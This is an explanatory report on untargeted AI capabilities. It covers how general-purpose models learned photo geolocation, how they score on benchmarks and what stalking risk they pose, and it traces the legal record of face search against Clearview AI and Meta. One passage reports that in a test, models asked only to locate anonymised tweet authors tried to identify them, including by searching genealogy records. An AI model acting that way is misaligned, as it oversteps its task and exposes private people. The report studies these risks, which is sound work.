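# How AI labs can handle dangerous capabilities they did not aim for: photo geolocation and the precedent of face search

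## What an untargeted capability is and when it is dangerous

Developers train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on broad data, and people can use them for many tasks. This training tends to produce abilities that the developers did not set out to build. One is photo geolocation, which means inferring where someone took a photo from its visible content, without location data stored in the file. The ability can help a rescue team or a stalker, so a company that finds it in a model has to decide who gets to use it. Companies faced a similar choice earlier over face search, which means finding a person's name or other photos of them by matching a picture of their face against a large image collection.

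*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes tests in 2025 of OpenAI's model o3 on old personal photos that had never been online. One showed a home-made flag among rocks on a trek in Nepal. The blogger cleared its metadata by pasting a screenshot into MS Paint and saving it again, then flipped the picture left to right. o3 placed it just north-east of Gorak Shep, a settlement near Everest base camp, give or take eight kilometres, and the true spot was within that margin. o3 got other photos wrong, placing a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest and a Californian dorm room at Ohio State University.

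One reader objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* that Everest is the obvious guess for anyone planting a flag in those mountains. That may be so, but it makes little difference to the person in the photo whether the model recognised the rocks or guessed from the habits of trekkers.

### How a model learns places from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest account of where this ability comes from. It describes CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with text. The researchers collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. For wide coverage, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from common words in English Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles. That list is bound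 to include many cities, beaches and mountains, though nobody put them there for the sake of geography.

CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes a similarity score s for all N × N combinations of image and text, of which only N are real. The penalty for image i is

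−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

which is small when the image scores much higher with its own text than with the other 32,767. Each text incurs a matching penalty, and training adjusts both parts of the model to bring the average down.

That formula has no term for location. But suppose a batch includes captions about trams in Lisbon, Melbourne and San Francisco. Any visual detail that separates Lisbon from Melbourne, such as the wall tiles or the slope of the street, helps lower the penalty, so training strengthens the model's response to it. Over 400 million pairs, the model learns a good deal of geography this way.

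Radford and colleagues say they "noticed" during development that CLIP could recognize places and had a primitive ability to read text in images. They then built a test to measure place recognition. On an older test, with a million reference photos to compare against, CLIP did about as well as several systems designed for geolocation, though not as well as the best.

If this explanation is right, a model should be best at locating the places that people photograph most. The limited evidence supports this. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave o3 ten photos. It identified the exact resort in a photo from Costa Rica but placed a photo of central Illinois in Japan. The reader concluded that o3 did best on tourist destinations, and the blogger found that this pattern fit other people's tests too.

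A model's ability at a task is limited when it hasn't been trained for that task. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how well CLIP could sort street-view images of Los Angeles into eight districts. The off-the-shelf model got 39% right. After they retrained its image part on labelled photos of those districts, it got between 76% and 82%. More than half the test photos were taken at the same location as a training photo but faced another way, so some of the gain may come from memorizing particular street corners. Even so, the gap gives a rough idea of how much targeted training adds.

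A chatbot that accepts photos runs on a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Such a model can combine what is in the picture with what it learned from reading. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test involving a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, correctly placed it in Cape Town, while two weaker models got stuck on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better world knowledge and vision, which every developer of such models wants for other reasons.

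### What counts as untargeted

An untargeted capability is an ability that arises from general training, without the developer training for it or setting it as a goal. Developers train for an ability when they choose data, tasks or rewards to produce or improve it. They set it as a goal when, for instance, they choose between two versions of a model by how well each one does it. Measuring an ability because they are worried about it does not make it a target.

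An untargeted capability may still be one that the lab expects. By the time OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), general improvements in its coding models had brought three sharp jumps in cybersecurity skill. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the level that its safety rules class as "High".

The meaning of "emergent" is less settled. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) uses it for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, often with a sudden jump between. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that many of the jumps came from the scoring. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, which rises from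 3% to 59% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9. An untargeted ability can also develop without a jump. CLIP's average performance on tasks outside its training rose smoothly with computing power.

A capability also differs from a tendency to misbehave. When Anthropic asked models to work out where the people who wrote anonymised tweets lived, the models regularly tried to identify them. In one case, two of the models searched surname or genealogy records after a user's memorial post gave a grandmother's surname. These attempts reflect how the models behave, since the task was only to find a place. But a model that has no such habits and does exactly what its user asks can still lead a stalker to a victim.

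### Four cases

CLIP's developers describe its photo geolocation in a way that fits the definition. It is less clear whether the same skill in later chatbots was untargeted. Daniel Kang, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks resembling GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate Street View images, because such tasks are hard to do and easy to check. The blogger replied that models such as GPT-4o, which had probably had less of that training, did almost as well on one benchmark. A later result gives Kang's suspicion some support. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, ran 200 photos through several OpenAI models and found that the median error of the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was nearly twice that of o3. If the skill depended only on general ability, the newer models would probably have kept it. Outsiders cannot settle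 the question without a list of o3's training tasks.

Geolocation is clearly a targeted capability in a model built only for that purpose, such as PIGEON. Lee and colleagues retrained CLIP, which made its previously untargeted knowledge of Los Angeles a targeted capability.

Face recognition in a vision-language model can be untargeted as well. Radford and colleagues showed CLIP photos of celebrities and had it choose each person's name from a list. It was right 59% of the time with 100 names and 43% with 1,000, though nobody had given it a dataset for the purpose. Dedicated systems did better, but the researchers expected more powerful models to need fewer pictures of a person to connect the face with a name. A face search company, by contrast, targets the ability from the start. It computes a face template (a list of numbers that lets software compare faces) for every picture it collects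 and builds its index from these templates.

Skill at finding software flaws can be targeted or untargeted, depending on the model. Anthropic reports that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for this skill and that it came from general gains in coding and reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that model as the first the company had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities. An untargeted ability becomes targeted if a lab finds it by accident and then deliberately develops it.

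Whether an ability was targeted doesn't determine whether it is safe, but it does affect how easily a developer can remove it. A developer who regrets a targeted ability can often leave out the training that produced it. CLIP had no separate geography training to leave out, because it learned about places like Lisbon from the same captions that taught it about things like trams.

### What makes an ability dangerous

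CLIP can also tell many kinds of flower apart, which raises little concern. Geolocation is more troubling partly because the harm falls mostly on people other than the user, namely those who appear in a photo or once posted it. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) list stalking, targeted harassment and mass surveillance among the risks, and point out that people typically neither know about such inferences nor have any control over them.

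Low cost can also make a capability dangerous, even when it is well below the level of the best human experts, because most people who might misuse it could never have hired one. Skilled analysts could locate photos long before chatbots could, and Anthropic argues that what protects most people from them "is not secrecy so much as cost". In a related test, on linking a person's accounts across platforms, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to work through a set of simulated posts that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) noted that in April 2025 photo geolocation came with a $20-a-month subscription.

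A dangerous capability is usually dual-use, meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends, so a lab cannot simply block it. Fortune (2026) explains the term with an earlier Claude model whose skill at finding software flaws could help both hackers and the defenders who fix those flaws. The user's purpose is also not always clear from the request. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might be the first step of a repair or of a break-in. The purpose is even harder to infer when a user uploads a photo and asks "Where is this?"

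Grainge and colleagues list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the uses of geolocation. The 25 models they tested did much better on photos that resemble social media posts than on generic street views, and they concluded that the models' strengths lie more in harmful uses than in useful ones. That conclusion may be premature, because about 85% of the social-media-like photos contained legible text, which makes any photo easier to place.

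### The model and the product around it

Users deal with a product, and the model is only one component of it. Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of an ordinary street in El Granada, California. The o3 model spent nearly seven minutes writing code to crop and enlarge parts of the image, including a car's licence plate. It did this 25 times. Its first guess was about 200 miles off and its second was right. Willison then discovered that ChatGPT had been giving o3 his approximate location, which spoils the test, although o3 also gave convincing answers for photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires. Google's Gemini openly cited his location in its answer. When he used Gemini 2.5 Pro through the developer interface instead, the model confidently named a restaurant in the wrong town.

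Cropping tools and web search add to what a model can do. Anthropic avoided this problem in its photo test by withholding metadata, reverse image search and all other tools. Test results can also be misleading when refusals and filters hide what a model can do. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable location in 61% of Grainge and colleagues' trials, largely because it declined to answer, so that figure is a poor measure of what the model knows. The distinction between model and product also matters for remedies, because a company can add a filter to a product without retraining the underlying model.

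### Suppress, gate or release

A lab that finds a dangerous capability in its model has three broad options: suppress it, gate it or release it openly. Suppressing the capability means making it unavailable to all users, either by removing it from the model or by blocking its use. Gating means limiting it to approved users or purposes. Open release means making it available to any user of the product. The strongest form of open release is publishing the model's weights, its trained parameters, because anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the lab cannot recall the copies.

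A single product can mix these. OpenAI gave paying customers GPT‑5.3‑Codex, but its systems sent some risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, and security researchers could apply for full access. Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, by offering it as a "gated research preview".

A lab that does nothing about an untargeted capability is in effect releasing it openly, whether or not the lab knows the capability exists. A general-purpose model ships with everything it has learned, and a user only has to ask. OpenAI released CLIP this way in 2021, publishing the code and the trained weights. Radford and colleagues had seen that the model could recognise places and name celebrities, and they warned that people would need to study such models carefully before deploying them.

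## How well general-purpose models locate photos

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the typical error of general-purpose models in locating photos ranged from a few hundred metres to a few hundred kilometres. Much of that spread comes from which photos the testers chose and how they counted errors.

### From clues to a place

Radu Casapu, who won the 2025 GeoGuessr world championship, starts with the country and then narrows down the region. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how he placed one photo of a road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus pointed to northern Portugal or to Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

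Models write similar explanations, but their answers can differ. In the Stags Head example, two models mistook the pub for a more famous one, yet Sonnet 5 chose Wellington and Opus 5 chose Melbourne. Older models made similar mistakes. An article carried by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a 2025 test with a photo of a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right, but many chose Scheveningen, a different seaside town, because of the wheel.

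A model that can search the web can check its guess. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) gave several chatbots a seaside photo from Chile and described the results in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). ChatGPT picked out the pier, then found a 2023 Chilean government document that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini began with the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, damp winds cross coastal mountains. The fact-checkers use both methods themselves. They warn that after a wrong first guess, searching tends to gather material that supports it.

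A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer. James Hays, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, suspects that models recognise a country all at once and then look for evidence to support it. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a study he worked on, scored explanations from 0 to 100 by how well they matched those of expert GeoGuessr players. The experts averaged 57 when compared with one another. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44, and small open-weight models scored between 22 and 29. A language model that had the right answer but not the photo scored 18 by making up clues. Cropping out a street sign that a model mentions may therefore not make the photo much harder to place.

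### Measuring the error

All the distance measures are based on the error, which is the distance between the model's coordinates and the true ones. Half the guesses have an error smaller than the median, and half have a larger one. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) explains that researchers report the median alongside the mean because a few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate the mean, while the median reflects the typical case. Researchers also report the share of guesses that fall within a fixed radius, usually 1 km (roughly the right street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) or 2,500 km (continent).

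Median error is a poor measure of a model's best guesses, which matter most to a person who doesn't want to be found. Anthropic tested its Sonnet 5 model and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same photos. Their median errors were almost identical, at 384 km and 385 km, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 5.

Many tests use the GeoGuessr score, which runs from 0 to 5,000 points. The company doesn't publish its scoring rule, but Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, reverse-engineered it. For an error of d kilometres, the score is about

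S(d) = 5000 · exp(−d / 1492.7)

which gives these values:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

For small errors, each extra kilometre lowers the score by about 3.3 points. That makes sense for a game in which most players struggle to find the right country, but it is a bad way to measure the danger to someone with a stalker. Errors of 500 metres and 5 km differ by only 15 points, yet a stalker who is 500 metres off can walk the nearby streets looking for the house in the picture, while one who is 5 km off has to search an area a hundred times larger.

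The scoring method can change which system ranks first. When fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 added up GeoGuessr points over ten photos, GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao scored highest. ChatGPT placed most of the photos more precisely than either, but it had more bad misses.

For this reason, the investigative group Bellingcat built another measure, the Mean Log Score (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). It runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the distance, so a tenfold improvement counts the same at any distance. Cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. Under the GeoGuessr formula, the first improvement is worth 15 points and the second about 1,260.

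### Results on ordinary photos

In August 2025, Grainge and colleagues published results for 25 models on four sets of images. GPT-4.1 did best on the photos that resemble social media posts, most of which contained legible text, and placed 61% of them within 1 km of their true location. The best open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36% of the same photos within 1 km. On 3,000 Flickr photos, which were more varied, GPT-4.1 placed 19% within 1 km. It did far worse on 500 street views from around the world, placing only 11.6% within 100 km.

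Models are no longer weak on street views. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a version of Street View in which they could turn, zoom and move along the road. On 80 locations chosen to avoid famous landmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,550 points, the score it would get if every guess were 141 km off. Being able to look around gave it an advantage over the models in the 2025 test, which saw single images.

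Anthropic's September 2026 test is much larger than most. The company took 6,000 Flickr photos with precise location tags, balanced them across continents and hid the tags from the models. The models had no search or other tools.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
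| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The gap between Opus 5 and the two Mythos models is much wider in median error than in the share of photos placed within 1 km. The Mythos models seem to have improved most on photos that Opus 5 could place only in roughly the right part of a continent, and less on photos with enough detail to identify the street.

General-purpose models now compare well with a system built to locate photos. Haas and colleagues trained that system in 2023 on more than four million photos, mostly from Flickr. Its median error was 333 km on one standard set of Flickr photos and 383 km on another, about the same as Sonnet 5's in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's photos were probably easier, because it had removed pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups and vector art, but that seems unlikely to explain a median as low as 37 km.

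Bellingcat's October 2026 test used 52 photos that had never appeared online, chosen to be harder than those in its earlier rounds. Several models placed at least 10 of them (19%) within 1 km. The top performers, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, placed more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho still concluded that no model was close to reliably finding the exact spot, and that human investigators remain necessary for work where a mistake could lead to deaths.

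In the smallest test, fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 took ten pictures from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and removed the coordinates. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of the ten within 1 km. The free version of Gemini had a median error of 259 km, and DeepSeek's model 420 km. The fact-checkers ran the test only once, and with so few photos, a couple of harder ones could have raised ChatGPT's median to tens or hundreds of kilometres. Still, the test shows that a free chatbot can sometimes locate a private photo very precisely.

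### Are the models better than people?

Anthropic concluded from its Flickr test that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photos. Its chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, compares the models' median errors with those of GeoGuessr players, which Haas and colleagues had collected in 458 matches. The median error was 151 km for players in the top division (the best 0.01%), 174 km for the next group, and 1,714 km for the much weaker Gold Division.

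But the players were looking at Street View, not the Flickr photos, which made their task easier in some ways and harder in others. They could turn around and move down the road, while the models got one still picture. However, Street View includes long stretches of road that nobody would think to photograph, whereas people tend to post pictures of places that interest them. GeoGuessr also made the locations harder with each round of a match. Haas and colleagues say this is why their own system did worse in the matches than on its separate test set, where its median error was 44 km. Top players would probably also do better than 151 km on a random selection of Street View locations.

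Tests that give people and models the same scenes are more informative. Talreja and colleagues used scenes from popular GeoGuessr maps and checked whether each answer named the right country. Casapu and another top player got 97%, a third got 90%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 91%. Naming the country is a coarse test, and these models are now old. In July 2026 Casapu thought perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the best models. He expected a well-trained model to be a harder opponent than a person, because even top players make mistakes.

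Mao and colleagues used 42 rounds from the world finals of 2023 and 2024, for which they had the players' guesses. The better of the two finalists averaged 4,770 points per round, equivalent to an error of 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, averaged 4,352, equivalent to 207 km. Its average rose to 4,646 when the researchers stopped it from moving along the road, since many models waste their limited steps wandering.

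This comparison isn't quite even either. The players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state coordinates without a map. Taking the better of two human guesses each time also sets a higher bar than any single player would. Some models scored badly because they left rounds unanswered. Claude Fable 5 used up its steps before answering in 15 of the 42 rounds, so its low average of 2,821 points is a poor measure of how much geography it knows.

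As of November 2026, the best players were still ahead of every model tested in the closest available comparison, although Mao and colleagues did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-6. The claim that models have superhuman skill at locating ordinary photos remains plausible but unproven. Proving it would require testing expert players and strong models on the same photos.

Most people who might misuse the ability are far below champion level. On the Street View images in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025), the human benchmark was a mean error of 5,633 km. Occasional very large errors raise that mean, but it gives some idea of how much a chatbot could help an untrained person.

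### Memorised photos and hand-picked photos

A model could do well on a public set of photos because it saw those photos, with their locations, during training. This may have happened with the Flickr collection that Anthropic used, which is public. The company ran a second test with pictures from after the models' training data ended and reports a similar distribution of results. Bellingcat and the Chinese fact-checkers avoided the problem by using unpublished photos. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues took the same precaution with nine models in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, and point out that few researchers do so.

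Mao and colleagues similarly worried that the models might have memorised the championship rounds, which millions of people could have watched or discussed online. They compared each model's score on those rounds with its score on 80 locations they had picked themselves. The models ranked almost identically on the two sets, and 19 of the 23 did better on the new locations. Memorisation would more likely have led to higher scores on the championship rounds.

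A model can also locate a photo that was not in its training data because other photos of the same place were. Haas and colleagues checked four standard test sets and found that between 58% and 77% of the photos were taken within 100 metres of a photo in the training data. Good results on such sets may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model locates photos of back roads and ordinary suburbs.

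A high score on a public photo set may not predict how well a service locates private photos. GeoSeer claims on its website to place 67% of the photos in one public set within 1 km, while GPT-4.1 placed 19% of the same set within that distance in the test by Grainge and colleagues. But GeoSeer's free version was less precise than ChatGPT on most of the ten private phone photos. Ten photos are too few to establish why, but one would expect this pattern if GeoSeer had already indexed the public photos or others taken nearby.

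Results also depend on which photos testers include. Anthropic calculated its 23.7% after filtering out photos that seemed impossible to place. The share across all uploads would be lower, because people's camera rolls have plenty of dinner plates and blank walls. Bellingcat chose difficult pictures, which tends to lower the measured success rate.

People also can't reliably tell which of their own photos are safe. Before their test, the Chinese fact-checkers rated how hard each photo would be to locate, from 1 to 10. They gave a 1 to a photo of a Los Angeles street with a landmark building and a clear bus stop sign, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six systems located a photo from Spain, rated 5, to within 1 km.

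### From a kilometre to a front door

Few tests measure accuracy more finely than to within 1 km. A circle with that radius covers about 3.1 square kilometres, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested something closer to the situation that worries people. They took 500 photos with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, many at private homes, and posed for selfies and other pictures themselves. They asked 13 models "Where is it?" and had them reply with an address. They set their threshold at a radius of 564 metres, which covers almost exactly one square kilometre, because California's privacy law treats location data at least that precise as sensitive.

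Gemini 2.5 Pro got within that distance on 19.7% of the photos and GPT-5 on 17.4%. When GPT-5 could offer three addresses, at least one was close enough for 22% of the photos. The researchers also recruited 268 people with little or no geolocation experience, who could search the web and got within that distance 6% of the time.

The models did best on photos of people in public places. They did worse on photos of homes, and worse still on photos of an identifiable person at home. They did worst on photos whose only clues were reflections in a car body or a pane of glass, where the average model got within 564 metres on 3.5% of the photos. Luo and colleagues included these because of a 2019 case in which a stalker found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka with the help of a reflection in her eyes.

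Median errors can mislead in this test because they cover only the photos for which a model gave an address. GPT-4o had a median error of 0.40 km, compared with 4.35 km for GPT-5. But GPT-4o answered for only 13% of the photos, presumably the easy ones, and over the whole set it was no more likely than the untrained people to get within 564 metres. Claude Opus 4 usually gave no usable address either, but when the researchers told it to reason through the visual clues first, it answered for 94% of the photos it had left unanswered, with a median error of 21 km.

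The real risk may be lower than these numbers suggest. The researchers deliberately included house numbers and licence plates in their scenes, and every photo in the main set came from California. That limits the error of anyone who recognises the state, and may help explain why the untrained people had a mean error of only 140 km. But the models date from 2025, and the test leaves out what a stalker can do after a model has narrowed the search to a neighbourhood. He can compare the house in the photo with Street View images or go and look.

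He may also have many photos. Suppose a model has a 17.4% chance of getting within 564 metres on any one picture, and each result is independent of the others. The probability that it succeeds at least once in ten pictures is 1 − (1 − 0.174)¹⁰, or about 85%. The probability would be lower for ten photos of the same house, because they tend to lack the same clues. He would also have to work out which guess was right, though several guesses close together would be a strong hint.

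Even a rough location is dangerous for some people. Someone who has left a violent partner and moved to another city may depend on the partner not knowing which city. A guess that is 20 km off would not reveal the address, but the partner could use it to decide where to start looking.

### Locating people from their posts

Models can also infer a location from text. A model trained on text about bus routes, local television and regional slang can connect them with a place, even if its developer never intended that use. Anthropic tested this on a public collection of tweets from 2010 that carried location data. The company kept 1,697 users whose tweets clustered around a likely home, hid the locations, replaced the usernames with codes, and gave each model one week of a user's posts. The models had a search tool, but a filter blocked any query that contained one of the codes or copied a run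 of words from a post.

The median error was 20.1 km for Mythos Preview, 21.7 km for Opus 5, 26.4 km for Kimi K3 and 31.3 km for Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 did better than Sonnet 5 even though it chose to search for only 57% of the users, while the Claude models searched for nearly all. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km. The models had a week of posts per person, and the users were concentrated in far fewer places than the photos, so these figures don't mean that text is more revealing than photos.

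Anthropic found that at least one of six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of their homes. Of these, 95 had mentioned a specific place, such as a dormitory, a named venue or a street. Another 17 had named nothing so specific, and the models worked from clues such as dialect, sports teams and transit lines. The company attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck, since a guess at the centre of a city will sometimes fall near a user's home. Without those 23, the share falls to 6.6%, and it would be lower still for any single model.

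The tweets had been public for 16 years, so Anthropic also checked whether the models had memorized them. It gave the models the codes for 185 users but none of their posts. No model did better than always guessing New York, so the main results probably reflect inference from what people wrote. Those results may understate what a determined person could do, because Anthropic restricted searching and did not let the models build up a profile over several rounds. Even under those limits, the models differed much less in accuracy than they had on photos, and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was about 6 km less accurate than the best model.

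## What courts and regulators did about face search

Face search has a much longer legal record than photo geolocation, and most of it concerns one American company, Clearview AI. Few people had heard of the company until January 2020, when the New York Times described its business. Lawsuits followed across the United States, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia opened investigations. Some of these actions changed what the company sells, while others ended in large fines that it has apparently never paid.

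### How Clearview's search works

The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a ruling by a British appeal court, describes how the product works:

1. Programs called crawlers go through public web pages and copy pictures that contain a face, together with some accompanying data.
2. Software converts each face into a template.
3. The company stores the template in a searchable database, which holds tens of billions of them.
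4. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software computes a template for that face too.
5. The software finds the stored templates that are most similar, and the customer receives a report with the matching pictures.

The report also links to the pages where the pictures appeared, and the customer can usually find a name there, perhaps in a staff directory or a tagged wedding photo. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) that the pictures can also reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion, depending on where they were taken.

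Two pictures of the same person never produce identical templates, so the software has to accept near matches, and in a large database some of those will be wrong. Clearview's database held more than 60 billion photos in 2025, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, which relied on the company's own claims. If the software wrongly matched one in every billion photos of other people, a search would return about 60 pictures of the wrong people. Because of these errors, a match is a lead for an investigator to check.

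Different laws apply at different steps.

| Step | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| Copying photos | European and Canadian privacy law; the EU's ban on scraping faces |
| Computing templates | Consent laws in Illinois and Texas; European rules on biometric data |
| Storing templates | Rights to see and erase one's own data; deletion orders |
| Selling searches | Illinois's ban on profiting from templates; a 2022 court order |
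| Running a search | Whatever rules bind the customer |

American law has mostly not restricted the copying of photos for face search. Clearview copied pictures that were already public, and, as the Seventh Circuit noted, nobody accused it of hacking or trickery.

### Consent and fixed damages in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before collecting a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or a face scan. The act does not count an ordinary photograph as an identifier, so Clearview could copy a picture of someone in Chicago without breaking this law, but it needed the person's consent to compute a template from their face. The act also forbids companies to sell identifiers or otherwise profit from them.

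Clearview had no practical way to comply because it had no contact with the people in its pictures and would have had to identify them before asking their permission.

BIPA also lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator to act. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal costs, and a judge can order the company to stop. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. This matters in face search because people rarely find out that a stranger has looked them up, or what the stranger did next.

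In 2023, the same court decided in *Cothron* that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year for four years could then claim fixed damages for 2,000 scans, or at least $2 million. State legislators responded in 2024 with an amendment that limits damages to one recovery per person, so the same worker could claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the employer had been reckless. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses by Holding BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) calls the ruling a victory for businesses facing "astronomical exposure" in pending cases.

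The amendment presumably helps Clearview, which may have dozens of pictures of the same person. But a million Illinois residents with claims of $1,000 each would still be owed $1 billion. One estimate valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024.

### Facebook and Texas

The largest BIPA settlement concerned a much milder use of face templates. When a user uploaded a photo, Facebook's software compared the faces in it with templates of the user's friends and suggested names to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, arguing that Facebook had never obtained proper consent. Facebook settled for $650 million, and a federal judge approved the deal in 2021. The Seventh Circuit lists several smaller BIPA settlements, including $92 million from TikTok and $35 million from Snap. Google had chosen years earlier not to offer face search to the public, but it still paid $100 million to settle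 a case about how Google Photos grouped pictures by face.

In November 2021 Meta, Facebook's recently renamed parent company, announced that it would shut down the tagging system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. The recent $650 million settlement in a single state probably contributed, but Meta did not give it as the reason.

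A 2009 Texas law also requires companies to get consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sued Meta in February 2022, after the company had already shut down its tagging system. In July 2024, Meta agreed to settle for $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice the Illinois sum. The Texas case can't explain why Meta stopped, but it does give any large company a reason to hesitate before starting something similar.

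### The ban on private sales

In its early years, Clearview offered access to private companies, wealthy individuals and police at every level of government, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). noyb names Walmart and Bank of America among the users. Plaintiffs in the later class action alleged that some members of Congress, whom they called the company's political allies, also had access.

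On 28 May 2020 the ACLU and groups representing domestic violence survivors, sex workers and undocumented immigrants sued Clearview under BIPA in an Illinois state court. The groups' members had particular reasons to fear face search. For example, a woman who has changed her name and moved away from a violent partner may still appear in the background of someone else's photo, and a single search could reveal where she works. The plaintiffs asked the court to make Clearview delete templates it had computed without consent and stop collecting more.

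The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, the two sides settled the following spring, and on 11 May 2022 the court signed a consent order, which is a settlement that a court can enforce. The terms appear in the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*. The order permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, apart from narrow exceptions in BIPA. It also bars Clearview from giving access to any government body in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

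Clearview also agreed to several smaller terms. It would stop giving individual police officers free trial accounts without their employers' knowledge. Illinois residents can upload a photo and ask the company to block their face from search results, including results for police, and Clearview promised to spend $50,000 advertising this option. It also agreed to keep trying for five years to filter out photos taken in or uploaded from Illinois.

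The order restricted access to Clearview's database but did not require the company to delete it. Clearview could still sell its matching software for customers to run on their own pictures.

The threat of BIPA damages seems to have prompted Clearview to drop its private customers, and the consent order then made that change permanent. In early May 2020, before the ACLU sued, Clearview told a federal court in another BIPA case that it was closing the accounts of all customers outside government. The company may have hoped to head off an injunction, and without the order it could have gone back to private customers once the danger had passed.

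The ban applies nationwide, which is striking because BIPA is a state law that protects people in Illinois. A judge applying it after a trial might have limited the remedy to them, but Clearview agreed to the broader ban to settle the case.

### A settlement paid in shares

Other people had filed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judicial panel sent eleven of these suits to a federal court in Chicago, which combined them into one case. The combined case covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, with separate groups for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, where state laws gave them stronger claims.

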